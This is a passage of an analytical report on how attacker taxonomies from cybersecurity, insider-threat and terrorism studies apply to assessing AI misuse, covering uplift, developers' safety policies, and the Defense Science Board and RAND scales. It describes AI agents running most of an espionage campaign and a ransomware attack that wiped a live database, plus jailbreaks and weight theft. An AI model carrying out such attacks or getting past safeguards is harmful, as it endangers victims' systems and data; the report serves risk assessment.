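# Attacker taxonomies from cybersecurity, insider-threat and terrorism studies, and their use in assessing AI misuse

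## What an attacker taxonomy is, and what an AI misuse assessment needs from one

An attacker taxonomy sorts possible attackers into kinds by characteristics such as skill, funding, access and motive. An attacker here is any person, group or state that would deliberately do harm; researchers also use the terms "threat actor", "threat agent" and "adversary". Well-known taxonomies include the cyber threat tiers of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, the operational capacity levels of the research organisation RAND, and the Threat Agent Library of the chipmaker Intel. Researchers who study insider threats and terrorism have their own typologies.

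AI developers now need a similar taxonomy. Before they release a model, they have to judge whether it would help an attacker build a weapon or break into a computer network, and the attacker could be a bored teenager or an intelligence service. The older taxonomies were not designed for this. Whether they are still useful depends on which of their parts still have a clear meaning when the attacker can use a capable AI system.

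### The parts of a taxonomy

Suppose, as an invented example, that a water company worries about three attackers.

| Attacker | Skill | Budget | Access | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bored teenager | low | under $500 | none | curiosity |
| Ransom gang | high | $200,000 | none | money |
| Disgruntled technician | medium | under $500 | passwords to the pumps | revenge |

Skill, budget, access and motive are dimensions, the characteristics on which the company compares attackers. Each row is a profile, which lists a separate value for each dimension. "Disgruntled technician" is also an archetype, a named typical attacker with a fixed profile. Staff can use the name instead of listing the values each time.

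A tier is a step on a scale that orders attackers from less to more capable. If the company ranked its three attackers by skill and money, the gang would be in the top tier and the technician in the middle. But the technician already has the passwords, and might do more damage to the pumps than the gang could. Tiers are easy to use, but they hide details like the technician's access. Profiles include such details, so they require estimating more values.

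### Withstanding an attacker and helping one

The water company wants to know which attackers its pumps must withstand, which is the usual question in protective security. A defence that stops a strong attacker will normally stop a weaker one of the same sort, so the company can pick the strongest attacker it is willing to pay to stop and design its defences against that attacker.

In an AI misuse assessment, by contrast, the model is the attacker's tool, and the assessor asks what a given attacker could do with it that they could not do without it. A stronger attacker does not necessarily gain more. The gang's programmers may gain little from a model that writes attack code, while the teenager gains a lot.

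Developers face both questions, because an attacker can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as well as misuse the model through its ordinary interface. The attackers of most concern for misuse can be of much less concern for theft. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes an example from the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in Google DeepMind's safety policy of September 2025. Google DeepMind reasons that the attackers who would gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources, and that such attackers are unlikely to be a serious threat to weights secured at the third of RAND's five levels.

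### Uplift and capability thresholds

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can do with an AI system over what they could do with the tools they already had. For a single harmful task it can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success | attacker, tools plus the model) − P(success | attacker, tools alone)

An assessor has to fix the attacker, the task and the "tools alone" before this number means anything.

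Developers use uplift to set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which their published frontier safety policies call for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "novices" meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach "High", and already during development for those that reach "Critical".

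OpenAI also considers the attacker when choosing which risks to track this closely. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused with existing tools at that scale, at that cost, or by that attacker. A familiar kind of harm can therefore meet this criterion if a new kind of attacker becomes able to cause it.

Measured uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the attacker. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a freely downloadable rival already gives the same help as a new model, the new model can still show large uplift over the tools of 2021, but it might show none over the tools of the current month. Two developers could therefore correctly report different uplift for the same model and the same attacker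 if they used different baselines.

### Where the attacker enters a test

Developers test for dangerous capabilities in three main ways, and each builds in an attacker, whether or not anyone has described one.

Automated tests give the model questions or tasks without a human participant. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research, and the VCT, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, has 322 questions on laboratory problems, written by PhD-level virologists. Assumptions about the attacker are implicit in which tools the model gets, how hard the testers work to draw out its best performance, and how many tries they allow. Zhang asks whether "pass@5" or "pass@100" (success in at least one of five, or of a hundred, attempts) better reflects an attacker's time and money. If a model succeeds on 3% of independent attempts, it passes at least once in five tries about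 14% of the time, and at least once in a hundred tries about 95% of the time. The second figure applies to an attacker who has the time and money for a hundred attempts, can tell which one worked, and does not get caught during the others.

The software around the model raises the same problem. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that a benchmark runs the model in one set-up, while real attackers might build a better one.

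In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. The assumed attacker therefore has the same skills, time and materials as the specialists the developer hired. According to Zhang, the red-teaming of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 suggested that the model speeds up research but produces no truly novel insights. This result is informative about attackers who are already experts, but it is weak evidence about beginners, who may need only the ordinary knowledge that an expert finds unremarkable.

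Human uplift trials come closest to measuring uplift as it is defined. Researchers give one group of participants the model, withhold it from a comparable group, and measure the difference in performance. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices worked on biosecurity knowledge tasks. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with ordinary internet search. I would not apply this ratio to other attackers, because both groups were novices, the tasks tested knowledge rather than laboratory work, and the models (including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) are well behind those of late 2026.

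### How developers describe attackers

If every test involves an attacker, a developer's policy should describe that attacker in enough detail for someone to design the test. Zhang checked whether the policies do this for the twelve developers with a published frontier safety policy as of 21 April 2026, collecting every description of an attacker involving CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The table lists the main descriptions.

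| Developer and policy date | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Feb 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "moderately skilled actor", e.g. with undergraduate-level understanding of the field |
| Anthropic, Apr 2026 | people with e.g. an undergraduate science or engineering degree; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | none |
| G42, Feb 2025 | individual with "only introductory biology experience" | "a determined actor" |
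| Google DeepMind, Sep 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic, Jul 2024 | a malicious non-expert, or an expert | talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, Apr 2026 | "small cells of low or moderate skill actors"; "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | only a yardstick: work that takes expert teams a month or more |
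| Microsoft, Feb 2025 | expert with PhD-level education; "medium-skilled actor" with e.g. a science or engineering education | "low-skilled actor"; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | "novice" with a basic technical background; "an expert"; "terrorists" | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | none | none |

When developers give concrete details about an attacker, the most common is education, which Amazon, Anthropic, Magic and Microsoft all specify for at least one attacker. Only Magic, a small developer of coding models, also specifies how much time and money its attacker has, and a tester could work directly from that description. Google DeepMind and Meta rely on labels such as "low to medium resourced" and "high-skilled". Microsoft also uses such labels for cyberattacks, but gives education levels for weapons. Four of the twelve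 developers don't describe an attacker.

Almost everything in the table is about skill or resources. Motive comes in only through words like "terrorists", "malicious" and "determined".

Several of these developers also promise realistic tests. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of the effort it expects from attackers, and Microsoft wants testers to allow for the resources attackers would have. Zhang objects that nobody can check such a promise if the developer has not specified the attacker. This seems right, since a tester can't work out from a term like "low-skilled actor" how much effort is realistic. Zhang read only the developers' policies, though, and their reports on individual models may be more exact. The survey also leaves out developers that have no policy. Zhang notes that DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release their weights for anyone to download and so cannot recall them,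 have largely not published descriptions of attackers.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that would substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 the example was the "expert-backed teams" in the table, and on 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised this novel-weapons threshold again. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The attacker is now a "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international universities. A model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it to make weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. This is much closer to a profile than the earlier wording, because it gives a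 budget, an education level and the expertise the team lacks, though no length of time. The policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's April 2025 thresholds for cyberattacks are defined by what the model can do and don't specify an attacker. The Critical threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI first placed a model at this level on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The skill of the person instructing such a model may matter little, which leaves the questions of who can get access to it and what they want.

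OpenAI has also announced a revision of the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite is already in progress. The measures in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern how models are monitored, aligned and contained, not how attackers are described. The table's wording for Google DeepMind and Meta comes from version 3.0 (22 September 2025) and version 2.0 (8 April 2026) of their policies, respectively. In its policy, Meta commits to considering attackers' money and their access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories, but the descriptions Zhang quotes give no figures for any of these.

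### Why not assume the worst attacker?

A sceptic could reply that developers do not need better descriptions of attackers, because they could assume the worst one, such as a state with the best specialists and plenty of money. The sceptic would argue that a model this attacker cannot misuse is safe for anyone else to use.

This method can clear a model, because if expert testers with good tools and unlimited tries cannot get it to complete a dangerous task, a weaker attacker is very unlikely to manage it. But the method is useful only while models fail the test, and Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that clear rule-outs at the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. A developer in this position has to estimate how much risk the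 model adds, and testing the worst case does not show how many attackers that capable exist.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose four state programmes each make one attempt at an attack, and a model raises their chance of success from 80% to 82%. Suppose also that 2,000 novices each make one attempt, and the model raises their chance from 0.1% to 0.4%. The states have the larger uplift per attempt, but the model adds 0.08 expected successful attacks by states and 6 by novices. A state's attack would have to do 75 times as much damage for the two groups to add equal harm. (It might. The point is that the assessor has to ask.)

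Anthropic has used this kind of reasoning to decide which attackers to defend against. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders, meaning attackers who use access the company gave them, from the scope of one of its security standards. Anthropic argued that the relevant weapons risk came from large numbers of users reaching a model without its safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past those safeguards, a likelier route to this than theft, and said few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument is reasonable about numbers but incomplete, because one insider who stole the weights and published them would give everyone the model without its safeguards. A count of attackers therefore has to include people whom another attacker could equip in this way.

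### Three tests for a dimension

The following sections apply three tests to each dimension. The tests are original to this report and do not come from any of the frameworks or policies.

1. Can the dimension's value be stated separately with and without AI?
2. Can a test or a risk estimate be conditioned on it?
3. Is there evidence that it changes how likely or how large the harm is?

The first test follows from uplift being the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and without it. If a beginner produces working attack code with a chatbot's help, a taxonomy with a single category for skill doesn't make clear whether it records the beginner's own low skill or the skill shown in the code. A dimension can pass this test even if its value is the same with and without AI. The technician at the water company, for example, wants revenge in both cases.

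Conditioning on a dimension means holding it at a stated value. For example, researchers can recruit only participants with a biology degree, cap spending at $10,000 or stop the trial after three weeks. They cannot recruit people who intend mass murder, but they may still be able to estimate the risk separately for attackers with and without that intent. This is why the second test allows for a risk estimate as well as an experiment.

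The third test is needed because a dimension can be easy to state and measure yet make no difference. Language models can write persuasive emails for phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign of a surge after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, and an industry group's count fell suddenly after March of that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web domains. These figures are too old to be much of a guide to phishing in 2026, and attackers' slow adoption of language models could also explain them. But they suggest that access to cheap web addresses limited phishing more than writing skill did, in which case a taxonomy that ranked phishers by writing skill would have measured the wrong thing.

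## Technical skill: the Defense Science Board's six cyber threat tiers

When AI developers give concrete details about an attacker, they mostly specify skill, which is also what a language model most obviously supplies. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) ranks attackers in six tiers, largely by skill. The US Department of Defense had asked the Board how to keep its weapons and networks working under cyberattack. A task force of 24 members studied the question for 18 months and needed a common way to say which attackers a given defence could stop.

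### Three classes, two tiers in each

The Board's three classes differ in what attackers can do with vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone break into a system or make it misbehave. Attackers in the lowest class exploit known vulnerabilities, those in the middle class can discover new ones, and those in the top class can create them in systems that are otherwise well protected.

| Tier | Who belongs in it | The Board's example |
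|---|---|---|
| I | People who rely on others for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack | Phishing emails from an unknown sender |
| II | More experienced people who can build their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities | Spear-phishing, in which the email seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | People who find and use unknown malicious code, can hide software deep inside an operating system, and steal personal and corporate data to sell to other criminals | none |
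| IV | Organised, well-funded teams of professionals, criminal or state, who discover new vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them | Flame, a highly complex virus that came to light in 2012 |
| V | States that plant vulnerabilities in commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery | Altered hardware in the target's systems (for Tiers V and VI together) |
| VI | States that combine cyber operations with all their military and intelligence capabilities, and can do so at scale | Project GUNMAN, a Soviet operation against US typewriters |

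The Defense Science Board draws the tiers as a pyramid. A vast number of attackers can operate at Tiers I and II, but only a few states, among them the United States, China and Russia, can operate at Tiers V and VI. The Board also assigns each tier a nominal level of investment that an attacker would need to operate there. It describes the investment for Tiers V and VI as billions of dollars and years of work. At the low end, it notes that ready-made attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000, and that almost anyone could use one against a known vulnerability the owner had not fixed.

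The Board draws the boundary between the first two classes in two different places. Its summary puts everyone who exploits known vulnerabilities in the lowest class, including the Tier II attackers who write their own tools. Its main chapter describes the lowest class as people who rely on other people's code, and counts tool-writing as a mark of the middle class. This difference hardly mattered in 2013, because someone who could find a new vulnerability could almost certainly write code. It matters more when a person who cannot program can ask a model to find new vulnerabilities and write the code.

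The Board used the tiers to choose a response. It thought that good defences, properly implemented, could stop attackers in Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the Department would need plans for limiting the damage as well as fixes for known vulnerabilities. The Board considered full defence against Tiers V and VI impossible, so it wanted to deter those attackers instead.

### The typewriters of Project GUNMAN

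Between 1976 and 1984, the US Embassy in Moscow and the US Mission in Leningrad received sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters that Soviet engineers had bugged. The engineers had replaced a bar inside each machine with one that looked the same from outside but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The device contained circuits of a kind that engineers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had never seen. It sent its data in short bursts to evade American countermeasures and used parts of the typewriter as an antenna.

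The operation depended on more than engineering. Soviet agents could insert the devices because they had unrestricted access to the machines at customs checkpoints. Their reputation for hiding microphones also helped, because it led the Americans to look for little besides audio bugs. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service that had suffered a similar attack tipped it off. Even then, about 25 NSA engineers worked six days a week with X-ray equipment, and it took several months to recover the machines and find the alteration. At first the engineers could not agree whether the odd component was Soviet work or a memory circuit that IBM had added.

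GUNMAN illustrates Tier VI well, but it also shows that the upper tiers involve much besides technical skill. A team with equally good engineers could not have done it without access to the typewriters in transit.

### Three qualifications

The Defense Science Board adds three comments about strong attackers. The first is that they use the simplest method that will achieve their aim, partly to hide among the many weaker attackers and partly to avoid revealing their best techniques. Simple methods are often enough. In US military exercises, friendly teams playing the attacker invariably got into the Department of Defense's networks with Tier I and II methods.

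The sophistication of an attack is therefore a lower bound on what the attacker can do. A crude phishing email could come from any of the six tiers, but malware like Flame rules out Tiers I and II.

States may also employ criminals or companies as proxies, and a middle-tier group can then use capabilities from a higher tier. The Board was early to recognize this, and expected it especially in countries where the state and business are less strictly separated.

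Scale is one of the main differences between Tier V and Tier VI. The Board grants that Tier VI methods could probably penetrate almost any target, given enough time. But each such operation is slow and expensive, and Tier VI states stand out because they have the money, people and equipment to run many of them at once. Scale is also a major difference between Tiers III and IV, so two of the five steps between tiers are largely differences in the size of the organisation.

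### Capability without intent

The Board treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences, and divides threat into the attacker's intent and capabilities. It reasons that a large attack on the US power or water supply would require both. But it ranks the tiers by skills and resources, and has no separate scale for intent.

Some of the tier definitions include motives as well as skill. The Board describes Tier I attackers as driven partly by a wish to brag, and its definition of Tier III includes reselling stolen data. This makes it hard to place an attacker with Tier III skills who wants to cause a blackout. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a later survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, avoids this problem by treating an attacker's intent, choice of target and capabilities as separate parts of the description.

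The omission did less harm in 2013 than one might expect, because the Defense Science Board assumed that capability and intent went together in practice. It believed deterrence would keep working only because the attackers at Tiers V and VI were a few states with a lot to lose. It expected attackers who could not be deterred, such as terrorist organisations and lone individuals, to be in the low and middle tiers, where better defences could handle them. The Department could therefore infer something about intent from an attacker's tier, even though the tiers did not record it. If an AI model lets an undeterrable attacker do what used to require a higher tier, this inference fails for the attackers who are most dangerous to misjudge.

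### Which boundaries a language model can cross

The boundary between using known vulnerabilities and discovering new ones is much weaker than it was. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) trace how quickly this happened in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. The commonly used models of 2023 had limited hacking ability. Research prototypes built on the reasoning models of early 2025 could match junior penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. With the stronger models that followed around November 2025, the success rate of one such prototype rose by a factor of 16 to 25. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic limited public access to it.

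Models have also become better at combining the steps of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. By 1 December 2026, two models had solved the hardest practice network the institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The testers had not planted a flaw in it for the models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the same day with a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

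Team size is also a weaker boundary between Tiers III and IV. One person can run many copies of a model at once, and the copies can do work that once required a Tier III attacker to recruit enough people to form a Tier IV team. The attacker still has to pay to run the copies, but doesn't have to pay salaries or find people who are trustworthy and speak the same language.

Creating vulnerabilities seems harder for a model to take over, at least for hardware. A model might help design a modern equivalent of the typewriter bar, but it could not give the attacker physical access to the equipment, as control of a customs checkpoint would. Planting a flaw in software before it ships may be easier, because an attacker could conceivably do that without physical access.

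None of these test results shows that a beginner could get the same performance from the same model. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, linked the growing risk to the use of AI tools "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Users probably need less skill now that an OpenAI model has reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which does not assume a skilled user. A person using such a model still has to choose a target and get past the developer's safeguards, but the Board was not ranking that kind of skill.

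### Low-skilled attackers in practice

Anthropic's records of banned users give some idea of who asks a model for help with cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each attacker's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

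Skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. When Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the total, its correlation with the remainder was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the remainder (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally weak guide. The median attacker used 16, which the researchers think might have indicated a well-resourced and mature operation five years earlier.

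The tasks attackers gave the model were more informative. Most wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used it to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. These 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Over the year, attackers shifted towards such live operations, and Guru and colleagues found more people of low and middling skill among those making the shift. The share of attackers with a medium risk score or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, although better detection may account for some of the rise.

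The correlation of 0.28 may understate how much skill matters, because the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Highly skilled attackers may have avoided detection or used a model on their own computers. The score also measures how concerned Anthropic should be about an attacker, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Removing skill from the score left the ranking of attackers almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.96), but this is weak evidence that skill matters little, because removing one component from a sum of several often has that effect.

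The attacker with the maximum score of 100 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, in an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. The campaign used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used, and relied on openly available penetration-testing tools. It differed in the software around the model, which let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out most of the operation and choose the next steps itself.

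Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, in which an AI agent chains attack steps together, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. This seems slightly overstated, since building such a system in 2025 took considerable technical skill, though of a kind that neither the Board nor MITRE had a category for. A ransomware case from the following summer suggests that this skill did not stay scarce for long.

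In early July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an attack by someone it called JadePuffer. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) describes it as the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish, with nobody at the keyboard. Happe and colleagues also describe it as entirely the work of a model. CyberScoop more cautiously reports that the agent's work ranged from the first reconnaissance to the ransom note, but that it did not accomplish every step. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), published by the rival security company Expel, Aaron Walton also disputes the claim, pointing out that a person still directed the model.

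Walton also thought this person looked unskilled. The attacker had kept no keys for decrypting the victim's data and had given no working way to pay, so the extortion could not have succeeded even if the victim had been willing to pay. The break-in did succeed, and the agent wiped a live database. If Walton is right, the attacker could carry out an intrusion with the model's help but did not know enough to notice that the rest of the plan made no sense. This incompetence left the victim worse off, because a competent extortionist could have returned the data.

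JadePuffer's attack does not look advanced on the Board's scale because it began with a publicly known vulnerability. The new element was that an apparently unskilled person could get a model to carry out a long sequence of steps and retry the ones that failed. A taxonomy that sorts attackers by the novelty of the vulnerabilities they exploit does not capture this.

### Faster and cheaper, through known weaknesses

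By late 2026, the public record showed no wave of attacks through newly discovered vulnerabilities, which one might expect if models had made skill abundant. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) described a different sort of rise, a marked increase since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies were tracking a rise as well. The attackers mostly used ready-made software written for testing defences, and combined it with cheap open models or with access from illicit resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked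 rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

According to the NCSC, these agents worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched more exhaustively, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run at scale. They could find an exposed password in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. Skilled people seem to have kept an advantage in stealth, which the Board's strongest attackers valued highly.

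These findings fit the Board's comment that strong attackers use the simplest method that works. Models behave similarly. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A model that can find new vulnerabilities has little need to while old ones remain open, so the absence of novel attacks is weak evidence about what attackers could do with AI.

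It is better evidence about what limits the harm. In a forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, but expected the most significant development to be AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws. So far the first effect is the one seen in incidents. The timing also suggests that the ability to find new vulnerabilities was not the main constraint on attackers, since models had that ability by April and the marked rise began only in September. Cheap models and packaged tools are a plausible explanation, though a few months of incident reports cannot establish it.

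An attack that uses a packaged tool may now reveal little about the person behind it. Martin reports that the NCSC named one such tool, a framework called Artex, as the one attracting most attention, and that the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Traces of Artex show an investigator which software the attacker ran, but not whether the attacker was an intelligence service or someone who had just installed the program.

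### Novices in controlled trials

Incident reports rarely show how well an attacker would have done without a model, but a trial can. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI and its partners, models made novices about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions. The researchers held skill constant and varied the tools, which shows that a test can condition on skill.

A trial with only novices measures uplift at one skill level. To find out whether models narrow the gap between beginners and experts, researchers would need to test both groups with and without the model. Suppose the model raised novices' accuracy from 10% to 40% and experts' from 60% to 70%. Novices' accuracy would quadruple while experts' would rise by about a sixth, and the gap between them would shrink from 50 percentage points to 30. An assessor would still be wrong to treat a novice with a model as an expert. The relative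 increase also doesn't show how accurate novices become. Increases from 5% to 20% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but only the second would make a novice fairly reliable.

A ratio for answering questions is also hard to translate to laboratory work, where the participant has to carry out a long procedure by hand. If a procedure has ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If good advice raises each step to 80%, that chance rises to about 11%, nearly four times as high, so modest help at every step can have a large combined effect. But if one step depends on practised manual skill, and a novice gets it right 5% of the time whatever the model advises, the whole procedure cannot succeed more than 5% of the time. A laboratory trial has to score completed procedures as well as single steps to tell these two cases apart.

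Findings about skill in cyberattacks may not apply to biological weapons. An AI agent can carry out the steps of a cyberattack itself, as it largely did for JadePuffer, while a novice in a laboratory still has to follow the model's instructions. The same model could therefore remove most of the need for skill in cyberattacks but only part of it in biological weapons work. Automated laboratories would reduce this difference.

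### Recording skill with and without AI

Before capable models, a single skill rating could describe both a person and the attacks that person could carry out. There were exceptions, such as bought attack kits and the Board's state-backed proxies, but they were limited by what other people had already built or were willing to lend. A model can write something new for each user. An attack that uses a new vulnerability is therefore no longer good evidence that the attacker belongs in Tier III or above, because the skill may have come from the model. The attack still sets a lower bound, but only on the combined skill of the person and the tools.

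The Board defines a Tier I attacker as one who relies on others for the code, the delivery and the plan, and who uses known exploits. Someone who gets all three from a model meets the first part of this definition. If the model also finds a new vulnerability, the attacker no longer meets the second part and seems to belong to both Tier I and the middle class.

One solution would be to record only the skill that appears in the attack. This would suit a company defending its network, but it would be nearly useless for measuring uplift, because a single value for the attacker and the model combined doesn't show how much the model contributed.

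Recording only unaided skill is a more serious option, and there is a good argument for it. Skill with AI depends on the model, the software around it and whether the developer's safeguards hold, so it is not really a characteristic of the attacker and can change overnight without the attacker learning anything. It is also what the assessor is trying to find out, so including it in the description of the attacker would assume the answer.

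The two values therefore have different roles, but an assessor still needs both. Unaided skill is an input that researchers can fix when they recruit participants, while skill with AI is a result that is meaningful only when reported with the model, the tools and the date. For the bored teenager at the water company, an assessor might write "Tier I unaided" and leave that entry unchanged for years. The second entry might be "can exploit known vulnerabilities across a whole network, using a free agent framework and an open model, November 2026", and would need revising with each important release. Anthropic's risk score already has some of this structure, because Guru and colleagues score the attacker's profile separately from the model's contribution. In their example, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working, self-spreading attack while experimenting with a coding agent, so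 a single skill rating would be misleading about either the user or the program.

Attackers also differ in how much they can get out of a model. Two attackers with no knowledge of security may get very different results if one of them builds AI agents for a living. An assessor could treat this ability as part of unaided skill, but it is probably better to list it separately, since the Board's tiers measure knowledge of vulnerabilities and the 2025 espionage campaign depended on a different skill. How much this ability matters will depend on how much of the work is built into ready-made tools. Happe and colleagues argue that the skill needed to use or develop offensive tools has already dropped sharply, and frameworks like Artex supply much of the orchestration.

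With this change, skill remains a usable dimension for AI misuse. An assessor can state an attacker's skill separately with and without AI, and can recruit test participants by skill at least up to the level of professional penetration testers, though not at the level of a Tier VI state. The evidence that skill still affects harm is more mixed. Low skill excludes far fewer people from cyberattacks through known weaknesses than it did in 2013. It probably still excludes many from attacks that have to stay hidden for months, from laboratory work, and from operations like GUNMAN, where a model could have helped with the circuit but not with the customs officers.

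The six tiers apply less well to AI misuse than the dimension of technical skill does, because each tier combines skill with money, organisation or motive, and AI does not change all of these at the same rate. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile attackers but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. A teenager who gains Tier IV capabilities from a model does not also gain a Tier IV team's budget or reasons for attacking.

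## Money, people and time: RAND's five operational capacity levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how AI developers could keep attackers from stealing their models' weights. It defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and puts figures on the money, people and time behind an attack.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
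|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major | None |
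| OC3: insider threats | An insider with much less expertise than the syndicate | No figure | Much less than the syndicate | No figure | Significant, e.g. a senior member of the research team |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | No separate entry |
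| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge in such fields | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state resources | Developed over decades |

An operation belongs to a level if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" one with these resources. An operation with a different mix of people, time and money can be at the same level if it could achieve about as much. RAND treats the names of the levels only as examples, and the definition takes precedence where the two conflict.

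### One attacker, several levels

RAND's levels classify operations, whereas the Defense Science Board's tiers classify attackers. RAND places experienced hackers at OC1 when they send the same attack to everyone, and a capable hacker group at OC2 when it goes after low-priority targets. The same group can run an OC3 operation against a high-priority target. State operations vary even more in level. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations those states care about most.

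This removes a difficulty with the Board's tiers. A crude phishing email from a Tier VI state reveals little about the state, but RAND's scheme can treat it as a small operation. The disadvantage is that nobody can look up an attacker's level. The water company would have to estimate how much effort an intelligence service would spend on attacking its pumps. That depends on what the service wants, which the OC levels do not record.

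### Uneven steps

The budget limit rises by a factor of 10 or 100 at each step, but labour grows at a different rate. The next table converts RAND's figures into days of work, assuming that "several" means four, OC5's "years" means four years, and a month has 20 working days.

| Level | Budget limit, relative to the level below | Days of work | Budget per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|
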